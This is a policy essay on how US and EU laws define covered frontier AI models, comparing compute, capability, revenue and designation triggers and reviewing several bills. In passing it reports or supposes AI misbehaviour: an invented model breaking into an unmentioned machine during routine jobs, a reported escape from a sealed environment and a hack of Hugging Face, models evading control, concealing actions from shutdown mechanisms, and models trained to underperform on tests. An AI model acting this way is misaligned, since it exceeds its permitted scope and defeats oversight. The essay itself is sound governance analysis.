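# Legal thresholds for frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities

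## What a legal definition of "covered" AI has to settle

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, operate computers on their own. The European Union and a few American states have placed special duties on their developers, such as publishing risk assessments and reporting serious incidents. Any law of this kind has to define which models or companies it covers. A model that meets the definition is a covered model. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or its developer under the law, whether a number, a test result or an official decision.

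Most of these laws set their threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Sexton, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, 2026). Newer American measures are based on what a model can do. An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (DLA Piper, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House in July 2026, would set duties according to what a system can do (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Its prospects are unclear. After the November midterms, the law firm Crowell & Moring saw bipartisan support for rules on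 frontier models but thought that divided government left their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

A vague definition can leave companies unsure whether a law applies to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that these companies may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by accident and be punished for it. Vagueness also harms the public through litigation and weaker protection.

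### Four separate questions

Debates about "the threshold" tend to treat at least four decisions as one: what the law covers, what triggers coverage, which duties follow, and what would justify stopping a release.

A legal definition can cover a model, a system or a developer. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system poorly drawn nearly everywhere. They propose defining a model as only the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The boundary can determine who is held responsible for a harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat,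 a chatbot application, of producing obscene material but did not blame the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had brought out the behaviour. Sexton notes that rules written for models will not cover products such as OpenAI Codex or OpenClaw, which connect a model to a computer so that it can act there, even though these products carry risks of their own.

A definition that covers developers usually includes a size test. California has a separate category for the "large frontier developer", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group advising the state, raises concerns about general measures of company size. Such measures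 could miss a company like DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm that built hugely influential models, and could cover a very large firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

Duties need not be the same for every covered company. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) observe in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that disputes over a threshold are often about the burden on one class of company, and that moving the threshold is a clumsy way to reduce that burden. They prefer exemptions, or tiers in which a small developer would report to the government without having to run the full set of tests.

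The power to stop a release is the easiest of the four to confuse with coverage. Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 treat the two separately: the framework that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in June, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

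| Question | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Developers | AI systems and the companies behind them |
| Trigger | Models above 10²⁵ training FLOP, and either over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Over $100 million of computing power, and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the systems |
| Duties | Test for four catastrophic risks, publish results, report incidents within 15 days, engage an outside evaluator | Keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down a model |
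| Ground for stopping | An agency finds a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk | The Department of Homeland Security deems a system capable of catastrophic harm |

In both proposals money and computation decide who is inside. Danger comes in at the last row.

### The kinds of trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a threshold as a simple decision rule: take a quantity of interest, compare it with a fixed value, and apply more scrutiny to whatever lies above. Designation works differently, since an official judgment takes the place of the comparison. These are the main kinds of trigger in laws and proposals:

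- Training compute: the developer adds up the arithmetic that training takes and compares the total with a figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Capability: testers compare what a model can do with a stated level of ability at a dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, gives the example of clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
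- Risk: analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is and compare the estimate with a limit. American aviation has one, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.
- Revenue or spending: the law looks at the company's accounts, as in the two proposals above.
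- Designation: a public authority decides that a particular model falls under the law, as the European Commission may do for models below the EU's compute line.

Drafters can also combine triggers, using "or" to widen a definition or "and" to narrow it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 switched from "or" to "and" within a few months of 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an early version covered models that met either a compute threshold or a capability test, while the final version dropped the capability test and required both the compute threshold and a training cost above $100 million.

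### One invented model and its test results

Capability and risk triggers depend on testing, which has its own vocabulary. For example, the developer of a model called Heron wants to know how much the model would help someone break into computer networks. Heron and all the figures here are imaginary.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Heron's developer builds twenty practice networks with known weaknesses, seals them off from the internet and counts how many Heron can break into. Given a one-line instruction and one attempt at each network, Heron breaks into four.

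The engineers then rewrite the instruction, give Heron a command line and a place to keep notes, and allow fifty attempts per network. Heron now enters eleven networks, raising its score from 20% to 55% without any change to its parameters. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the software that supplies the tools, memory and repeated attempts is called a harness. If a law covered models that could enter at least half the networks, Heron would be covered under the afternoon's test but not the morning's.

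A high score still leaves open how much Heron helps a person. So the developer recruits sixty people with no security training, gives all of them a search engine, and gives thirty of them Heron as well. Three of the thirty without Heron get into a practice network, against twelve of the thirty with it. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Here the success rate goes from 10% to 40%, and there are two natural ways to state the gain:

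difference: 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points

ratio: 40% ÷ 10% = 4

A large relative increase can be small in absolute terms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold, but it amounts to only 0.3 percentage points. A statute that refers only to "substantial" help leaves whoever applies it to choose between the relative and absolute measures.

So far Heron has run without safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep people from using a capability. The developer repeats the trial with the public version, whose filter blocks most requests about intrusion, and only four of thirty novices succeed. The capability is still in the model's parameters, so anyone who gets around the filter or obtains a copy of the model can use it.

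Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. The developer gives Heron a thousand routine maintenance jobs, and in two of them it breaks into a neighbouring machine that nobody had mentioned. Its propensity to do this, under those conditions, is 0.2%. Nobody could have predicted that figure from its score of eleven networks out of twenty. The conditions matter here too. Anthropic's framework would have developers report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

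Whether Heron counts as dangerous therefore depends on how much elicitation testers use, what baseline they compare it with, and whether its safeguards are on, so the definition has to specify all three. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 specified some of these conditions. Its definition covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, whether or not they came with safeguards.

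### What lawyers want from a definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions and traces each to European or American legal principles or to good legislative practice. Together, this list and later work on frontier models yield five qualities that can be used to judge any threshold.

A definition should cover the models that the law is meant to regulate. It should also exclude other models, since under the European principle of proportionality a rule may go no further than its objective requires. A single definition can fail in both respects. Schuett gives the example of defining AI as a machine that achieves goals, which includes harmless game-playing programs but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

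People should be able to know in advance whether the law applies to them, a principle European courts call legal certainty. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence" must guess at its meaning. An AI developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can measure capability only once the model exists, and the model's effect on the public only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that a law can hardly demand good practice with training data from a developer who learns after deployment that the law applied. The executive order of June 2026 poses a different problem because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the meaning seems likely to emerge inside the classified process. Developers may ask the government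 whether a model is in scope, which helps, but much less than a definition they could read themselves.

The definition should be hard to evade. Arnold and Bernardo single out distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs and gets similar performance with much less compute. Also, if companies alone judge whether a rule applies to them, many may just conclude that it does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York as an example. Outsiders therefore need some way to check whether a rule applies to a company.

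Finally, someone must be able to revise the definition. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed numerical threshold to become outdated by default, and think the law may end up still covering large models that have proved manageable while missing small ones that are dangerous.

No definition is likely to do well on all five. If a statute sets a numerical threshold, developers can easily know it in advance, but it is slow to change. A broad description of danger stays relevant for longer, but a developer may struggle to apply it to its own model. The right balance depends on the legal consequences of a model being covered.

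### Starting scrutiny and forbidding a release

Suppose developers release 200 models, ten of which are dangerous, and a test flags nine of those ten but also one in ten of the harmless ones. The test then flags 28 models, nine dangerous and nineteen harmless. It is quite a good way to choose models for closer study, since a regulator can examine 28 instead of 200. It would be a very bad basis for a ban, because about two thirds of the prohibited models would be harmless. The same error rate matters more for a ban because a wrongly flagged model is prohibited rather than just reviewed.

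Koessler and colleagues use the triggers for different purposes, largely for this reason. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, so they would use it as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed a capability threshold would have to add safety measures before going ahead. In theory, that decision should be based on limits on risk, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would use them only to inform it.

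A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress sets a much higher bar for blocking a model than for covering it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), links the draft to the company's June framework, where coverage depends on size. Blocking a model would require a federal judge's order and a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These grounds omit automated AI research, one of the four risks that the June framework would have developers test for, so a strong result on that test could start scrutiny but could not by itself lead to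 a ban.

Safeguards also count differently at the two stages. The 2023 order covered models regardless of their safeguards, whereas Anthropic's framework would take active safeguards into account by assessing the danger of models "as deployed". Heron could therefore be a covered model because of its eleven networks and still be lawful to sell because of its filter.

Whether the draft sets the bar too high is open to dispute, and the law would bind the company proposing it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Proof of imminent harm on this scale may arrive too late to be of much use. However, a government can already stop a model without defining frontier AI. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that American export controls led Anthropic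 to halt access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and that access returned on July 1. Even a carefully worded legal ground for stopping a model limits only the powers it mentions, which is presumably why the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

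## Training compute or capability as the trigger

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he questioned whether a law should count computations at all. His veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote, raised the alternative of judging a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, turns this into a proposal: Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. The argument for doing so has four premises:

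1. A law on dangerous models should cover models according to how dangerous they are.
2. Training compute is only a proxy for danger.
3. The proxy is getting worse.
4. Testers can measure capability well enough to use it instead.

Almost everyone agrees that training compute is a proxy. The first purpose of a threshold is to let developers know when the law applies to them, and it is much less clear that a capability test can do this.

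### Danger and coverage

Much of frontier regulation exists to find out which models are dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this as arguably its chief task for now. If a law covers a model only after there is evidence of danger, it cannot help to produce that evidence. A duty to add safeguards should be limited as closely as possible to dangerous models, but a duty to notify the government or run tests can reasonably apply to models that are only suspected of being dangerous.

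Capability is also an imperfect proxy for harm, according to Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, because harm also depends on who uses a model and for what. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that general capability matters even when a model has no special ability in weapons or hacking, because people rely more heavily on capable models and those models' failures do more harm.

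Some capability definitions do not refer to danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on general tests is no more than a year behind the best. The threshold in such a definition rises as the best models improve, which is what Maldonado wants. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would fall outside the definition once its rivals were far enough ahead, though it would be no less dangerous. A law meant to target danger has to name the dangerous capability and set a fixed level for it.

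### What the compute figure captures

Compute is at least easy to calculate. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs:

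6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the 10²⁵ line at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and well below the American lines at 10²⁶.

An outsider can check the compute figure against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at full speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, the example model would need 10,000 chips for about nine and a half weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips never reach full speed, but an outsider could still estimate roughly how much training took place from a data centre's bill.

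Training compute is informative because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Each of these relationships is approximate. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

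Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that builds language models, gives examples of small models beating large ones, such as Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforming BLOOM, with 176 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. BLOOM also came out two years earlier, and methods had since improved. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, sensibly replies that the best language models of their day had consistently been those with the most training compute.

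The primer draws on the work of Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler reply that this overlooks what a threshold is for. If crossing it only starts an inquiry, a rough proxy may be good enough.

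### How the proxy weakens

Even a rough proxy has to stay roughly right. Suppose that better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year. After two years, developers could reach the example model's ability with a ninth of the compute, about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model just as capable would escape both lines. The result depends on the assumed rate, but not very much:

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after two years | Time until that ability costs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
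|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | about 10 months |
| 3 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | about 6 months |
| 10 times | 1.8 × 10²³ | about 3 months |

The true rate of algorithmic progress is hard to determine because it depends on which ability researchers hold fixed and how they test it. This also makes it harder to use effective compute, a proposed fix that adjusts the legal threshold for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ actual FLOP in 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, points out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

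The training compute that developers use has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10²⁶. No model had crossed 10²⁶ when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023, but Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of over 200 such models by 2030.

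Distillation can reduce training compute without general progress in algorithms. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it and similar ways of reusing a model can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten, so a developer might reproduce the example model's ability with as little as 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They recommend that regulators account for this reduction when calculating a model's compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado.

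A trained model can also perform better if it uses more inference compute, the computation done to produce each answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before replying, and usually do better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually make up for a roughly 100-fold reduction in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, though each answer would take far more computation.

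*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that the gains from more inference compute level off, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more might be unable to use most of it. Adding inference to the legal total would also make the total depend on how people use the model, so the same model could be covered when one customer uses it but not when another does.

Specialised biology models show the limits of compute thresholds most clearly, since some are powerful in their field but take very little compute to train by the standards of chatbots. Pistillo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's AI chips. The 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of organisms. Because of the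 word "primarily", a general model could train on every known protein sequence and still fall outside the lower threshold, as long as most of its data was something else. General capability tests can also miss dangerous specialised models because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, a narrow system may score badly on them and still be dangerous.

So compute is becoming a weaker proxy for capability, but it does not fail for all models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of compute thresholds, expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever thresholds legislators set now. Cheaper models that match what the frontier could do a year or two earlier are more likely to fall below them. An ability that was dangerous in an expensive model may be more dangerous in a cheap one, because more people can afford to build the model.

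### Knowing in time

The fourth premise, that capability is measurable enough, is the weakest when a legal threshold must be applied early. A developer that can calculate a model's training compute in advance can secure its computers and book outside testers before the model exists. The EU's AI Act relies on this predictability. Its preamble notes that developers allocate compute before training and so can tell whether they will meet the threshold.

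Capability tests come too late for such planning. Pistillo and colleagues also object that there is no standard test, that evaluators can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model, and that checking a result takes much deeper access than checking how much compute was used. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Showing that a model lacks an ability is far harder than showing that it has one, since a better prompt or tool may bring the ability out later.

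Compute is not beyond dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on a run that crashed and had to restart. Another open question is whether to count post-training, the additional training that shapes a model after it has learned to predict text. EU law counts it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it was usually only around 1% of the initial compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10 to 20% of the total. Take a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training. If post-training is 15% of the total, the whole comes to:

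(9 × 10²⁴) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model exceeds the EU's compute threshold under one counting method but not the other. Companies close to a threshold will have a reason to prefer the method that keeps them below it, and American states could adopt different methods. Still, the choice of method changes the compute estimate by less than a fifth, whereas a better harness and more attempts nearly tripled the test score in the invented example of Heron.

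If a law requires testing only for models that have a dangerous capability, a developer may have to test a model to find out whether the law requires the test. Better tests would not solve this problem. Suppose a statute requires developers to test any model that can break into at least ten of a set of twenty practice networks. Nobody knows whether a new model can do that until somebody tests it.

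The legislature could require every developer to test every model, but then capability would no longer decide who has to test. It could instead apply the duty only to developers who already know that their model is dangerous, but that would reward those who never check. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers in general give companies an incentive not to investigate their own models, when the public depends on companies for most of what it knows about them. Government testers could do the work instead, but they would need access to models that the law does not yet cover, and the law would have to grant that access on some basis other than capability.

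The circularity affects only the duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Once test results exist, a law can attach consequences to them without this problem.

### Compute first, capability second

Proposals usually give the two measures different roles. Heim and Koessler would use compute as an "initial filter". Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would notify the government and test those models, and the results would help determine which safeguards they need. For example, if developers plan 300 new models in a year and 20 will exceed the compute threshold, only those 20 need testing for dangerous capabilities. If three of them reach the capability threshold, the heavier duties apply to those three, and the lighter ones continue to apply to the other 17. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided developers can drop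 them later if they prove unnecessary.

Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. The two-stage approach keeps the advantage of a capability trigger, which is that safeguards depend on what a model can do, and it lets developers know early whether they are covered. Its weakness is that the second stage cannot catch models that the first one misses. A model that reaches the example model's ability with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is never tested.

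One remedy is to set the compute threshold low enough to allow for improvements made after initial training. Pistillo and colleagues report that these improvements can be worth 5 to 30 times more training compute. A legislature worried about abilities typical of 10²⁶ FLOP would then set its threshold between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower threshold would cover more models, many of them harmless. More than 200 models had already passed 10²³ FLOP when Pistillo and colleagues were writing.

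Alternatively, a law can add a second criterion that covers some models below its compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a definition could include one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, and cover any model that meets at least one of them. For specialised biology models, adding a criterion is probably better than lowering the compute threshold, because a general threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many ordinary models. But the added criterion works only if an authority looks for such models or developers have a duty to report what they find.

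### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating large developers rather than models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, so the test isn't circular. The test also applies whether the company spends the money on training, inference or better algorithms, so it would cover the maker of o1-mini however little compute that model took.

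They compare AI with finance, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly, and contrast it with medicines, which stay the same once they are on the market. Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival state build powerful models, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each too small to meet a compute threshold. Duties that attach only to covered models would leave many of these dangers unaddressed.

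The proposal also has gaps. A billion-dollar threshold excludes a small company that distils a powerful model cheaply, which is already a problem for compute thresholds. The sample text also counts only research meant to produce models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would not cover a company that built only specialised biology models, however much it spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of this, since they present company-based rules as the main approach to frontier AI but not the only one.

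Spending is a good way to identify the handful of companies likely to build the strongest models, and a spending threshold should need revising less often than a compute threshold. However, spending can replace compute only as a first filter, because a regulator can't tell from a company's budget which of its models need stronger safeguards. A company that spends $1 billion a year may release a harmless model in March and a dangerous one in June.

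## How American orders and bills have worded dangerous capabilities

A law can use company budgets and compute totals to identify the developers worth watching, but at some point it has to describe the danger itself. American drafters have put that description in four places: the definition of a covered model, a later revision of that definition, the definition of the harm, and the grounds for an emergency order. Depending on where it appears, the same phrase about weapons can decide who must report to the government or have no effect until people have died. State measures such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly leave the description to developers, and the executive order of June 2026 leaves it to officials.

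### Capability in the definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to defining covered models by their dangers. Its term was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model with broad training data, many uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

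- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as" introduced these examples, so a model that posed some other serious danger could also qualify. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a developer could avoid the definition only by making the model itself less capable.

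In practice, the duty to report depended on compute, not on whether a model lowered a barrier "substantially". The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and it set interim compute thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in general and 10²³ for biology models. Those thresholds were still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used similar language for a different purpose. In the June 2024 version, coverage depended only on compute and training cost. The bill then addressed danger through the term "hazardous capability", defined as the ability to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The listed harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, at least $500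 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other threats of comparable severity.

A developer could claim an exemption from the main duties for a covered model that had no hazardous capability, but the developer bore the burden of proof. At first the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June amendments softened this to "reasonable assurance" and added that the phrase did not mean certainty. A developer who wanted the exemption before training still had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury. The assurance had to include a safety margin and allow for modifications after training. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to demonstrate it. A developer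 could cite an equally capable model that was plainly harmless, but this was not possible for a model more capable than any before it.

The bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 dropped the term "hazardous capability" and tied its duties directly to the risk of a "critical harm". The certificate probably made the earlier term unworkable, since few engineers could honestly swear, before training a model, to what it would be unable to do.

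### Compute now, capability later

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes to this definition, based on models' ability to pose CBRN or cyber risks, but only Congress could have adopted them.

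Under the Romney bill, a new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test of whether a model raised CBRN or cyber risks above a baseline, defined as what a person could do without access to a covered model. The office could then have prohibited the release of a model whose risks were "insufficiently mitigated". A developer's safeguards would therefore have counted in the decision about release, but not in deciding whether the law covered the model.

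The reference to biology added little, because a specialised biology model would still have needed 10²⁶ operations to qualify, a thousand times the 2023 order's interim figure for such models. The condition about American users literally excluded models that nobody could use yet, although the test was meant for models awaiting release. A court would probably have read the condition to include planned users, but clearer wording would have avoided the question.

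The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law, which is about as hard as amending the statute. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and parameters. They could not deploy a covered system unless they complied, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

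The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions dangerous abilities only as things for the programme to look for, and attaches no penalty to a bad result. A developer that cooperates fully could release a system that did badly on every test. The lack of penalties makes the bill's loose definitions easier to tolerate. A "loss-of-control scenario", for example, includes a system behaving contrary to its programming or operating beyond its intended scope, which describes a great many ordinary software faults. The government can reasonably collect data on something that broad, but it could hardly ban systems for it.

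### Capability in the definition of harm

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also covers models by compute. Its threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Duties depend on the developer's size. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that over three years had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. If a company reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed verifier would judge whether its framework was good enough.

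Dangerous capabilities come in through the definition of "catastrophic risk". All of these conditions have to hold:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The model would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives assistance that is "not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon; or commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

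The compute threshold determines which models need a report, regardless of how dangerous they are. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The definition tells developers which dangers their frameworks must address. The frameworks must also cover how developers decide whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk".

The single-incident condition can exclude large harms that are spread over many attacks. If a model helps a criminal group carry out 100 attacks that each cause $20 million in damage, the total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near $1 billion. The risk then counts only if a court treats the whole campaign as one incident. SB 1047 avoided this problem for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by counting "multiple related incidents" together. The FRONTIER Act also leaves open how a court should find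 intent in a model, which matters for crimes such as murder and theft that depend on it. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 handled this better, because its test was whether the conduct would be a crime if a human with the necessary mental state had done it.

### Capability as the ground for an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act uses the same definition for emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notice if time were too short. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable.

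Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures but leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Baker Botts, it also requires a judge's order, which only the Commerce Department could seek. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before going to a judge, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Both texts allow the government to act before a model has hurt anyone, so evidence of what the model can do could be enough if the danger were close.

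The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives, works differently. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described it as a power over models that the government deems too dangerous, and Asianet Newsable's summary was similar. The text is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside structured testing. A covered incident is any of the following:

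- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

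The government could not use this power against a model just because it had alarming test results; there would also have to be an incident. The threshold for an incident is low, though, because a loss-of-control scenario can qualify even if it hurts no one. The government's response would have to be proportionate, which limits the harm it could do by responding to a trivial incident.

The exception for testing could be hard to apply. The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Politico. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing and so was not a covered incident. The government would presumably reply that the test ended once the models were outside. The definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment,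 but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

The AI Kill Switch Act would initially base coverage on computing costs and revenue, but the Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule every year, taking capabilities into account. Coverage could therefore become capability-based without a vote in Congress, much more easily than under either Senate bill.

### Banning a capability outright

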